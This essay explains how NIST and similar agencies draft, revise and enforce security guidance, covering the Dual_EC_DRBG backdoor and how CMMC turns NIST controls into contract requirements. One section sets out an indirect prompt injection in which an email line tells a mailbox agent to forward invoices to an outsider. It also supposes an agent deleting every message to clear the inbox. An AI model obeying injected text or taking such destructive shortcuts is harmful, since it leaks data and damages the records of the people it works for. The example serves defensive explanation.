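# How government technical bodies write security guidance for new technologies, and what guidance for AI agents needs

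## Technical bodies, their security documents, and AI agents

Security guidance is written advice on protecting a system against attack, misuse and accident. Companies, universities and volunteer groups write it, and so do governments, mostly through technical bodies. These are public agencies whose staff test technology, work out how to measure it, and publish what they learn. The best known in computer security is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Department of Commerce that also maintains the country's measurement standards. Many people outside the US government read its publications on encryption, passwords and the protection of government systems, though most of them are not legally required to use them.

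NIST has recently turned to AI agents, systems in which a model connected to tools plans and takes actions towards a goal. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST asked developers, users and researchers what goes wrong with such systems and what helps. The request relies on the old idea that an agency can collect what some organisations learned from their own failures and help the rest avoid them.

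### Who writes the guidance

The main difference between a technical body and a regulator is enforcement. A regulator such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission makes binding rules and can penalise those who break them, whereas NIST cannot fine anyone. The *Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014* widened NIST's work on cybersecurity but stated that nothing in the Act gave any agency regulatory authority. Industry standards organisations do not regulate either, but they are private. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has national standards institutes as members, relies on experts from companies for much of the drafting, and sells its standards. NIST is publicly funded and provides its documents free of charge. An intelligence agency such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) knows a good deal about how attackers break into systems, partly because it does so itself,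 but it can publish only some of what it knows.

The categories overlap. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the US Department of Homeland Security, mostly advises companies, but it can also order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw by a set date. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) writes technical guidelines much as NIST does, but it also supervises operators of critical infrastructure, so it is partly a regulator. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is also a signals intelligence agency, and it publicly releases a security manual and a short list of priority safeguards, the Essential Eight. "Technical body" therefore describes a job more than a type of organisation. The intelligence agencies probably see more attacks than NIST does,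 but outsiders can check less of their reasoning.

### NIST's mandate

American officials were already disagreeing about who should do this job in the 1980s. A 1984 presidential directive made the NSA's director responsible for the security of all US information systems. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a web page from a US privacy group, reproduces a memorandum in which an assistant to a later NSA director wrote that the NSA had "engineered" the directive. Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) then moved much of the work to a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, which was renamed NIST later in 1988. The Bureau became responsible for standards and guidelines for federal computer systems, except classified and military ones. It had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only as far as it judged them consistent with what was needed to protect sensitive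 unclassified information.

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) made these documents a regular part of government work. NIST's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) Background* explains that the act requires every federal agency to run a security programme covering its own systems and those that contractors operate for it. The act also required NIST to write standards for sorting systems by level of risk and minimum requirements for each level. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 updated the law, reducing reporting and putting more weight on continuous monitoring.

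The section of the U.S. Code titled *Computer standards program* sets out NIST's current duties. NIST must let the public comment on proposed standards and guidelines. It must allow alternative solutions that protect equally well, and it may not require particular products. It submits its standards to the Secretary of Commerce and recommends how far they should bind federal agencies, but it does not decide whether to make them compulsory. It must also periodically assess whether its standards and guidelines are effective.

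The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act extended NIST's work on critical infrastructure, much of which is in private hands. Congress asked NIST to support a "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led" set of standards and practices, but provided no new money. It also ordered the Comptroller General, the head of the government's audit office, to study whether companies had adopted the standards, why or why not, and how well the standards had protected infrastructure. The White House had already begun to expand NIST's role. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a series of executive orders, beginning in 2013, through which three administrations recast NIST as the setter of national cyber standards. The Trump and Biden administrations later added AI to NIST's assignment.

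A centre inside NIST does part of that AI work. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when NIST (2025) reported a plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff develop security guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI models. NIST also gives the centre a trade objective, which is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Other agencies handle secret testing. Under a voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark for the most advanced models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

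The words "Super Intelligence" in the centre's latest name come from another executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September. He told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". For now, the new term covers exactly the technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, but Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days. Agencies need not alter older documents, so anyone looking for federal guidance on AI has to search under both names, sometimes for a single project. On 20 October, for example, NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) became NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays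 for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), while the drafts on the same web page kept their old titles.

### The documents

NIST publishes in several numbered series, listed on its *Publications* page. Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) are the formal standards. FIPS 199 sets out how agencies should sort systems by the harm a breach could do. Ross and Toth's *Understanding the NIST Standards and Guidelines Required by FISMA* calls it the flagship standard under the 2002 law. Special Publications (SPs) in the 800 series contain guidelines, recommendations and technical specifications on computer security. SP 800-53, for instance, is a catalogue of controls, which are single safeguards that an organisation can put in place and an assessor can check.

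The SP 1800 series consists of practice guides, which report on demonstration projects at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, where engineers assemble commercial products into a working example. Internal Reports (IR) present research findings, often as background to the other series. Corsec, a security-certification firm, lists one of each: SP 1800-37, on how a company can monitor its own network traffic once the TLS 1.3 protocol encrypts it, and IR 8504, on access control in NoSQL databases.

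Profiles and overlays are kinds of content, not publication series. A framework lists outcomes that an organisation should aim for, and a profile selects and ranks those outcomes for one sector or technology. SP 800-218A, for example, is a profile of NIST's framework for secure software development, written for people who build generative AI. An overlay adapts a control catalogue in a similar way. It starts from a baseline, which is a set of controls preselected for systems of a given risk level, and tailors it by dropping controls that do not fit the technology, adding missing ones and explaining the controls further. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines the result as a "fully-specified" set of controls. COSIS is to contain several overlays, and the proposed use cases include single agents and groups of agents.

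How much a document helps its reader depends heavily on its type. Least privilege, which means giving a user, program or agent only the access its task needs, appears in three NIST documents of different types. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 includes it in outcome PR.AA-05, in which the organisation sets access permissions in a policy, then manages, enforces and reviews them, with least privilege as one of the principles. A manager can use that outcome to ask whether anybody is doing the work. SP 800-53 makes least privilege a control, AC-6, under which the organisation allows only the access that users, or processes acting for them, need for assigned tasks. The control has optional enhancements, such as logging each use of a privileged function, and an assessor can ask to see the logs. SP 1800-35, a practice guide on "zero trust" networks (which check every request for access, wherever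 it comes from), describes how engineers installed and configured named products to enforce such limits.

An administrator can copy much of a practice guide if they own similar products and the vendors have not changed them since the guide was written. The sentence in the framework will stay true for decades, but an administrator cannot configure a server from it. NIST is not allowed to require particular products, so a practice guide can offer its products only as examples.

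### An agent with an inbox

Suppose an office worker connects an agent to a company mailbox and asks it to deal with messages from suppliers. The agent is a language model plus software that lets the model call three tools: read a message, open an attachment, and send a message. NIST defines agent systems similarly, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it to take a range of discretionary actions.

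A supplier's message arrives with an ordinary question about delivery dates and, further down, a line telling any assistant that reads it to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The model receives the worker's request and the supplier's message as text in the same input. If the model follows the extra line and sends the invoices, the attacker has succeeded with a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. NIST calls this case "indirect" because the attacker plants text where the agent will find it instead of interacting with the agent directly.

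Several old safeguards apply. Least privilege would mean that the agent can read supplier messages and write drafts, but only a person can send them. An allowlist, which permits only the listed connections or actions, could restrict outgoing mail to addresses the company already deals with. The company could also limit the damage from malicious attachments by opening them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program's or agent's actions from reaching other systems.

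None of these measures fully solves the problem. The allowlist stops the agent from sending invoices to an unknown address, but it also stops the agent from answering a new supplier, and it doesn't block an injected instruction to send a colleague false bank details. A sandbox around the attachments doesn't help when the harmful action goes through the email tool, which the agent is supposed to have. Least privilege depends on what the task needs, and "deal with messages from suppliers" doesn't specify that, whereas a payroll clerk's job description usually does. Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. NIST asked for comment on the risk, among others, that an uncompromised model does damage while pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. For example, an agent trying to clear the inbox quickly might delete all the messages.

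### Why a public body, and what has to be true

Suppose the company loses its invoices this way and works out what went wrong. To use invented figures, turning the episode into a document that strangers can use would cost $40,000 in staff and lawyers' time, and the document would save each of 500 other firms $1,000. Those firms would save $500,000 in total, but the company would gain nearly nothing, because it has already learned the lesson. Economists call the benefit to the others a positive externality, and firms supply too little of anything whose benefits go mainly to other people. Publishing the document also admits a failure to customers and possible plaintiffs, may show attackers where to look, and helps competitors.

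Companies and volunteers still publish some guidance. Software vendors explain how to secure their own products because customers who are harmed stop buying, and volunteers write a good deal through groups such as the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. But a vendor has little reason to recommend a rival's product or advise against using its own, and a consultancy may prefer to sell what it knows rather than publish it.

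A public body can pay for the writing of guidance, but it still has to get the lessons from the organisations that suffered the failures. Congress tried to make this easier in 2014 by barring agencies from regulating anyone with information given to NIST for its voluntary infrastructure work. It was still difficult when NIST requested comments on AI agents. NIST encouraged respondents to include concrete examples and case studies, but warned in the same notice that it would post all relevant comments publicly without redaction, which gave firms good reason to leave out embarrassing incidents, even instructive ones.

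Underinvestment explains why guidance might be scarce without government. It does not show that government guidance works. For that, four premises have to hold:

1. **Lessons recur across organisations.** What went wrong with one firm's agent will go wrong with others' unless somebody warns them. If most failures are peculiar to one set-up, there is little to pass on.
2. **They are general enough to write down.** A rule about one email product helps that product's users. A rule that fits every agent may shrink to "manage access appropriately", which nobody can act on.
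3. **The text reaches those who need it in time.** They have to find it and understand it before their own failure, and before the technology has moved on.
4. **Following it helps more than it harms.** Safeguards cost money and working time, and bad advice can displace better practice.

Meeting one of these premises can make another harder to meet. Longer drafting and review may remove bad advice, but it delays the text, and wording general enough to survive a change of technology may be too vague to help today. The last premise is also hard to meet, because everyone who follows a rule bears its cost, while only those who would otherwise have failed gain from it. For example, a safeguard that costs $2,000 and halves a 1% chance of losing $100,000 saves $500 on average, so a firm that adopts it is worse off on average even if the danger is real. The safeguard may still be worthwhile overall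 if the loss also falls on customers or other outsiders, as it often does.

NIST treats several of these points as unsettled for agents. In its request, it asked which threats to agents differ from those to ordinary software, how far developers and users of agents have adopted existing guidelines, what hinders adoption, and whether some established security practices may be entirely wrong for agents.

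## How a security publication is drafted, reviewed and revised

A request for information, like the one on AI agents, comes early in a procedure that can take years. NISTIR 7977, an internal report, describes that procedure most fully (NIST, 2016). It explains how NIST develops standards and guidelines for cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. Its deadlines and promises apply only to cryptography, but NIST's other security documents go through broadly the same stages.

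### From a need to a final text

Work starts when NIST sees a need for a document. Congress, the President or the White House budget office can assign the work. Otherwise NIST's staff choose it, looking at whether new technology or new attacks have changed the problem, whether many organisations would use the result, and whether people in the field consider the problem practical to address. NIST can start considering new guidance soon after publishing the last document. In May 2026, 13 months after NIST revised its guide to handling security incidents, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) asked which real incidents would justify new guidance on AI. Nelson noted that the working definition NIST shares with CISA covers attacks on AI systems but not, for example, phishing messages that attackers improve with AI.

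Staff then announce the project and ask for information. They may publish a list of questions, as they did for agents, or a concept paper proposing what the document should cover. When NIST (2025) released the concept paper for its AI control overlays on 14 August 2025, it also opened a Slack channel where outsiders could comment as the work progressed. For cryptography, staff must also check whether a standards organisation already has a suitable standard, because federal policy is for agencies to prefer such standards to their own where practical.

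Many projects include a workshop. NIST held one in April 2025 on its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop*, participants wanted less overlap with other frameworks, guidance on how to implement controls, and advice suited to organisations of different sizes. Some also wanted a separate part on data governance. NIST held online working sessions from August 2025, then issued a preliminary draft and held a workshop on it in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that one theme was how stable the profile would remain over time.

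NIST's staff, often with contractors or colleagues from other agencies, write the initial public draft. NISTIR 7977 sets a minimum comment period of 90 days for a new FIPS and 30 days for a Special Publication or a small change to an existing FIPS. The drafters then review the comments. For cryptographic documents, NIST has promised to post all comments, respond to them publicly and explain every substantive change. Staff can publish another draft if the text changes a lot, or if serious objections remain that another round might clarify. NIST makes the final decision, and commenters do not vote.

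The director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory reviews guidelines before release. A FIPS also needs the approval of NIST's director and then the Secretary of Commerce, which is partly why FIPS take longer. After publishing a cryptographic document, NIST periodically decides whether to renew, update or withdraw it. It reviews each FIPS at least every five years.

Commenting takes time and expertise, so most commenters are paid to do it by their employers, such as software vendors, consultancies, trade associations, universities and other agencies. The small firms that might gain most from the guidance probably have nobody to spare. Even specialists fall behind. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, warned of "fatigue" among researchers who lacked the time to follow everything NIST published. Ellen Richey, then Visa's chief risk officer, suggested that NIST pay for independent reviews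 of its most complex or important proposals. Both were writing for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, whose report *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) reviewed a failure described below. A draft may therefore attract few objections because it is sound or because hardly anyone read it closely.

### Incident response guidance, 1991 to 2025

The pace of revision can be uneven, as it was for NIST's guide to handling incidents. NIST published SP 800-3, on setting up a team to respond to computer security incidents, in 1991 and replaced it with SP 800-61 in 2004, 13 years later. A first revision followed in 2008 and a second on 6 August 2012, at intervals of about four years. The third, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), came almost 12 years and eight months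 after the second. In that time ransomware had grown into an industry and many organisations had moved their systems to cloud providers.

Public comment accounts for little of that delay. NIST released the draft of revision 3 on 3 April 2024, accepted comments until 20 May, and published the final text on 3 April 2025. The comment period lasted 47 days, about 1% of the time between the two revisions, and NIST took another 318 days to produce the final text. Most of the gap had passed before NIST released the draft. Starting earlier would therefore speed up such updates more than shortening the comment period would.

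Revision 2 of SP 800-61 was a guide to handling incidents that covered preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and the work that follows an incident. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Updated Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations* explains that revision 3 is a profile of Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and organises its advice under the framework's six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. In Nelson's summary, SP 800-61 used to help organisations build a new incident response function, whereas revision 3 treats incident response as an integral part of their security strategy.

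NIST's revision suits an organisation deciding who should be responsible for what, but it is less useful to an administrator who has just found an intruder and wants to know what to do next. NIST encourages readers to use the revision together with resources on a project website. Staff can update the website directly, which avoids another year of drafting but also lets them make changes without consulting anyone.

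### Competitions, joint guidance and committees

NIST sometimes asks outsiders to supply the content as well as criticise it. In January 1997 it announced that it would replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES). By then, an attacker could find a 56-bit DES key by trying every possible key. Cryptographers submitted designs for the new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and NIST accepted 15 of them in 1998. Researchers around the world tried to break the candidates and compared their speed. NIST narrowed the field to five in 1999, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It published the standard in November 2001.

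The competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms that should resist a future quantum computer, took longer, at seven years and eight months. NIST called for submissions in December 2016, accepted 69, made its first selections in July 2022 and published three standards in August 2024. Researchers broke many of the candidates during that time. An attack in early 2022 broke Rainbow, a signature scheme among the finalists. Another that summer, which ran on a single processor core, broke SIKE, which NIST had just kept for further study. Both schemes had been under public scrutiny for more than four years by then, so a 90-day comment period would probably have missed the weaknesses.

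In a competition, NIST first discusses the requirements in public, then publishes the criteria. It holds a conference in each round and explains in a report which candidates it kept and why. Winners give up intellectual property claims on their designs so that anyone can use them for free. Because competitions take so much time and staff, NISTIR 7977 recommends them mainly where experts have not agreed on an approach and a design needs a great deal of new analysis. Competitions also need a clear way to eliminate candidates. A researcher can prove that a cipher is broken, but there is no comparable test for advice on how to organise an incident response team.

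Security and intelligence agencies often publish joint guidance without releasing a public draft. Britain's NCSC and the US agency CISA released *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* this way in November 2023, together with agencies from more than a dozen other countries. Companies and research groups contributed, but the public saw only the finished text. This process lets agencies publish quickly and draw on what they know from secret work, and a single document can have the backing of many governments. However, outsiders cannot see which objections the drafters received or what they left out. Every signatory also has to accept the wording, so the advice tends to be general.

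Members of formal standards committees negotiate the text of a standard. X9, the US committee for financial services standards, began work on random number generation in 1998 and approved part 3 of its standard X9.82 in 2007. Committees can produce exact specifications, and companies that helped write one have a reason to use it. But Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, observed in the Visiting Committee's report that committees work by compromise and will often accept a proposal with one strong-willed backer if it seems harmless. Many committees also charge for their documents. NIST once approved an encryption method for storage devices by reference to a standard from the engineers' association IEEE. The IEEE text was free while NIST took comments, but researchers who wanted to check it later had to pay.

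| Procedure | Speed | Openness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guideline | One year from draft to final text for SP 800-61 revision 3 | Anyone can comment; NIST decides | Varies from broad outcomes to exact specifications |
| Open competition | Nearly 5 years for AES; 7 years 8 months for post-quantum cryptography | Anyone can submit a design or attack one; NIST chooses | Exact algorithms |
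| Joint agency guidance | Often fast, but outsiders rarely learn when drafting began | Agencies and the experts they invite | Mostly general recommendations |
| Standards committee | 9 years for X9.82 part 3 | Members take part; readers may have to pay | Usually exact enough to check conformity |

### The failure of Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 NIST published SP 800-90, a guideline on generating the random numbers that computers use to make secret keys. It described four methods for stretching a short random seed into a long sequence of bits that nobody should be able to predict. The NSA had supplied two of them, Hash_DRBG and Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST the other two. Dual_EC_DRBG relies on two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and the NSA had also supplied their recommended values.

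Whoever picked the points could have built in a backdoor. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It computes the point sQ and outputs that point's x-coordinate, except for 16 bits that it discards. It also computes sP, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes the next secret number. Now suppose that somebody chose the points so as to know a number d for which P = dQ. From one output, that person can try all 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities for the discarded bits and so obtain a short list of candidates for sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives

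d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which candidate was right, and from then on the attacker can predict the generator until it receives fresh randomness. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate d from P and Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether someone has it.

Discarding only 16 bits also left the output slightly biased, so it was not quite random. Discarding more bits would have removed the bias and given an attacker too many possibilities to try.

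Several people raised these problems before or soon after publication. The Visiting Committee's report includes the following warnings:

- **October 2004:** NIST staff asked where P and Q came from. The security firm Cygnacom replied that the NSA had told it not to talk about this.
- **2005:** A patent application by Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, with a priority date in January, described how the points could contain an "escrow key" and how to choose points without one. Members of the X9 committee, on which NIST and the NSA both sat, knew of the possible backdoor that year.
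- **2006:** Researchers showed that the output was biased.
- **August 2007:** Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the possible backdoor at Crypto, a leading research conference. The security writer Bruce Schneier publicised it in *Wired* in November.

NIST told Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and that it would keep the algorithm. It had already added a procedure for generating other points, but it still recommended the NSA's points and required them for products to pass its testing programme. NIST's staff later said they had left the design unchanged because the Defense Department was already using it and they thought a backdoor was unlikely. More than 50 tested cryptographic modules eventually included Dual_EC_DRBG, although that number doesn't show how many customers relied on it.

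NIST changed its position only in September 2013, after news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. On 10 September, six years after the presentation at Crypto, it advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the algorithm from the draft revision in April 2014 and published the revised guideline without it in 2015.

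### Would open comment have caught it?

In 2014 the Visiting Committee, which advises NIST's director, asked seven outside experts to look into the affair. They had about two months and relied largely on NIST's reconstruction of events. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a backdoor and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. Steven Lipner, a security manager at Microsoft, saw no clear sign of deliberate weakening by either agency. Preneel called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it was complicit.

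*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) gives NIST's explanation for approving Dual EC DRBG. NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked. The editing committee ignored or played down outside criticism, while a supporter of the algorithm on the committee wanted existing products to comply. Records were poor, and each author handled comments in their own way. According to the Visiting Committee's report, NIST's staff concluded that they had asked whether a backdoor existed, when the possibility of one should have been enough to reject the algorithm.

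Outsiders caught the problem, and NIST published the algorithm anyway. More openness might still have helped, because the early work took place in X9, where outsiders had little access to the drafts, and NIST then included parts of the committee's text in its own guideline without fully checking them. But another 60 days of comment in 2006 would probably have changed nothing, because NIST already knew about both flaws and did not have to respond publicly.

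The reforms in NISTIR 7977 deal with that weakness more directly. NIST now has to explain the origin of any constants in a new algorithm, release significant analyses it has received where the law allows, and respond to comments publicly. It must also identify the NSA's contributions if they significantly affect a document, although the law prevents it from naming some NSA employees. If these rules had applied in 2006, NIST would have had to explain where P and Q came from, but the NSA had told NIST only that it generated them in a secure, classified way. NIST would therefore have had to obtain new points, drop the algorithm or openly break its own rule.

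NIST also took public comment on the reforms, publishing a first draft in February 2014, a second in January 2015 and the final report on 31 March 2016. The first draft listed six principles, such as transparency and technical merit. The final report lists nine, including international acceptability and usability, which members of the expert panel had asked for. Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) described the report as an effort to regain credibility.

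Better procedures cannot replace people who can judge the answers. Kelsey thought the procedural changes might help but were mostly "not enough" to prevent a repeat. He put more weight on independent expertise, a different culture at NIST and a changed relationship with the NSA. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and in 2016 the two agencies' technical staff were meeting monthly. That contact has benefits as well as risks. The NSA's unexplained changes to the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s protected it against an attack that academic researchers discovered only later.

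Open comment is also likely to work better for cryptography than for most security advice. Shumow and Ferguson could show mathematically how a backdoor would work, but someone who doubts a recommendation about staff training or password rules usually has only experience and opinion to offer, which drafters can dismiss more easily.

### NIST's capacity

When NIST worked on Dual_EC_DRBG, it had no specialist in elliptic curves, and its cryptographers divided their time among many projects. Felten concluded in the Visiting Committee's report that this had led them to defer to the NSA. The committee urged NIST to hire more experts, and Preneel also wanted it to publish fewer documents. NIST later added cryptographers.

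NIST lost experienced people again in 2025. Matthew Scholl, who led its Computer Security Division, and about a dozen of his staff left that spring under the Trump administration's early-retirement offers. They left as NIST was taking on the Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays in addition to its existing catalogue. It is hard to tell from outside how much the departures delayed any particular publication. The White House also asked Congress to cut NIST's 2026 budget by $325 million. Congress did not adopt that cut in the spending law it passed in January 2026, but even with funding, NIST cannot immediately replace people who know the reasons behind earlier versions of a document.

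Contractors do part of the work. The 2025 incident response guide has four authors, one of whom came from a private firm, Scarfone Cybersecurity. Employees of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, wrote NIST's account of the April 2025 AI workshop. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST released on 22 October 2026, names only one author, who works for a company called Palydin. Contractors can continue work on drafts when NIST is short of staff, but NIST's own employees still have to decide which comments are right.

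## How voluntary guidance becomes required or expected

NIST cannot make companies follow its guidelines, but Congress, the White House, government purchasers, courts and insurers can, and they often refer to a NIST document instead of writing their own technical rules. The same text can therefore be optional for a bakery, a condition of sale for an aircraft parts manufacturer, and a defence in court for a retailer in Ohio.

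### Federal agencies and cloud providers

Federal agencies have the most direct obligation. FISMA makes FIPS compulsory for them and allows no waivers. An agency uses FIPS 199 to rate each system as low, moderate or high impact. FIPS 200, which NIST published in 2006, sets minimum requirements in 17 areas and requires the agency to meet them using the SP 800-53 control baseline that matches the system's rating. SP 800-53 is only a guideline, but agencies have to use it because FIPS 200 is binding. In Circular A-130, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also expects agencies to apply a new NIST guideline to existing systems within a year of publication, and to new systems as soon as they go live.

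Agencies can still tailor the baseline, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before authorising a system to operate. Inspectors general evaluate each agency's security programme every year. An agency that does badly can expect criticism from OMB and Congress but faces no fine.

The same catalogue applies to cloud companies that sell to the government. OMB set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies could reuse one assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing their own, and Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022. FedRAMP starts from the SP 800-53 baselines and fills in some of the choices that NIST leaves open. Taking part is voluntary, but a cloud company that stays out will find it hard to sell to federal agencies.

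### Defence contractors

SP 800-171 is a shorter list of requirements that NIST derived largely from the moderate baseline. It applies to companies that hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings that the government restricts but does not classify. A clause in defence contracts has required contractors to implement the list since the end of 2017. At first they mostly assessed themselves, and a 2019 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found that they had not implemented the requirements consistently.

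The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 companies hold only basic contract information and assess themselves each year. Level 2 companies hold controlled information. Almost all of them need an outside assessor to certify that they meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024). Level 3 adds 24 requirements from a related NIST document, SP 800-172. Under the timetable in ISI's *CMMC 48 CFR Clears Regulatory Review*, the Pentagon began requiring self-assessments in contracts on 10 November 2025, with outside certification following a year later. Where a contract includes CMMC, officials will not award it, extend it or exercise an option unless the company has a current passing result, according to the Pentagon's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024)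 in the Federal Register.

The assessments are expensive for small suppliers. The Pentagon estimated that a Level 1 self-assessment would cost a small company nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000, DefenseScoop reported. The estimate is probably higher for small companies because they have to hire outside help. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) puts a Level 2 self-assessment, which companies repeat every three years, at $40,691 for a larger company. The Pentagon estimated that outside certification, including the yearly affirmations, would cost about $105,000 for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one.

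None of these figures includes the cost of the safeguards. The Pentagon left it out because contractors should have been paying it since 2018. That is a fair way to estimate the cost of the new rule, but it understates what a company that never put the safeguards in place would spend. grc-eng's *C3PAO Assessment Fee* estimates that an already well-prepared company with fewer than 50 employees would spend $100,000 to $200,000 over three years, including repairs and consultants. The website is anonymous and labels the figure unverified.

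There may also be too few assessors at first. The *CFR 32 Digest* (2024), from the assessment company Coalfire Federal, summarises the official forecast that 8,350 medium and large companies would need outside certification, and that assessors would complete 135 assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth.

Under CMMC, the Pentagon also still assesses contractors against Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which dates from 2020, even though NIST replaced it with Revision 3 in May 2024. This gives contractors a stable target, but NIST's improvements do not affect certification until the Pentagon changes its rule.

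### One safeguard, from catalogue to fraud claim

Control SC-7(5) in SP 800-53 shows how a sentence of guidance can lead to legal liability. *SC-7(5) Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, on myctrl.tools, gives the text as "Deny network communications traffic by default and allow network communications traffic by exception". A firewall that follows it blocks every connection except those on an allowlist. The organisation chooses whether to apply the control at managed interfaces, such as the firewall between its network and the internet, for systems it names, or both. NIST includes the control only in the moderate and high baselines, so an agency need not apply it to a low-impact system. FedRAMP narrows the choice by specifying "any systems" where the organisation would otherwise name its own, as listed in Cloudaware's *SC-7(5) Deny by Default — Allow by Exception*.

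In SP 800-171, the safeguard becomes requirement 3.13.6. The requirement, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, repeats the sentence from SC-7(5) word for word and adds "deny all, permit by exception". NIST removed the choice of where to apply the safeguard. The accompanying discussion refers to the system's boundary and to identified points inside it.

The CMMC version, SC.L2-3.13.6, requires assessors to establish separately that the company denies traffic by default and that it allows traffic only by exception. According to the copy in Truyo's *SC.L2-3.13.6*, an assessor might ask whether firewalls and routers have a rule that refuses traffic that no other rule matches. In the worked example, an administrator decides that a new environment needs only outbound web traffic, notes beside each firewall rule why it is necessary, and regularly checks for unauthorised changes.

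A company that fails this check loses five of its 110 points. CMMC lets companies fix some missing requirements after the assessment, but generally only those worth one point. A contractor that met the other 109 requirements but left its firewall open would therefore not get even a conditional certificate. The contract clause quoted by ISI requires the specified level "prior to award for each contractor information system" that will handle the government's information.

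The obligation continues after the assessment. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rule (Federal Register, 2025), a company's status counts as current only if its compliance has not changed, and a senior official must affirm continued compliance every year. If the network team opens the firewall in March and the official signs the affirmation in June without checking, the company may have made a false statement to obtain government money.

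The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government does not have to show that a breach occurred. In March 2025 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the Act. It had reported a compliance score of 104 for SP 800-171, on a scale from -203 to 110. A consultant it hired later calculated the score as -142. The company did not correct the figure for almost a year, and by then it had received a subpoena. The case concerned the requirements as a whole rather than one firewall rule, but an open firewall lowers the same score.

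A company could satisfy every stage of this chain and still get little protection from a hijacked AI agent. The administrator in the worked example allows all outbound web traffic, so an agent behind that firewall could send stolen invoices to an attacker's website. To prevent this, the administrator would need an allowlist of destinations as well as types of traffic. The wording of SC-7(5) can cover such a list, but the example shows that an assessor may accept much less.

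### Validated encryption products

FIPS 140 applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. A federal agency that encrypts sensitive information must use a module that an accredited laboratory has tested and that NIST and its Canadian partner have validated. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a web page last updated in November 2026, lists more than 1,000 active modules. In a 2020 version of the page, NIST described unvalidated cryptography as "providing no protection" and said that it treats data encrypted that way as unencrypted. Vendors who want federal customers therefore have little choice but to apply for validation.

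FIPS 140-3 validation has been slow. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, Lawlor (2025) estimated that a typical validation at the lowest security level took about a year, including two to four months of actual testing. He also estimated that around 15 people ran the programme, with 236 modules in process. One Amazon module, tracked from May 2025 in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, waited 329 days for its review to begin. The review and the resulting comments took another 48 days. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a certification costs $200,000 or more.

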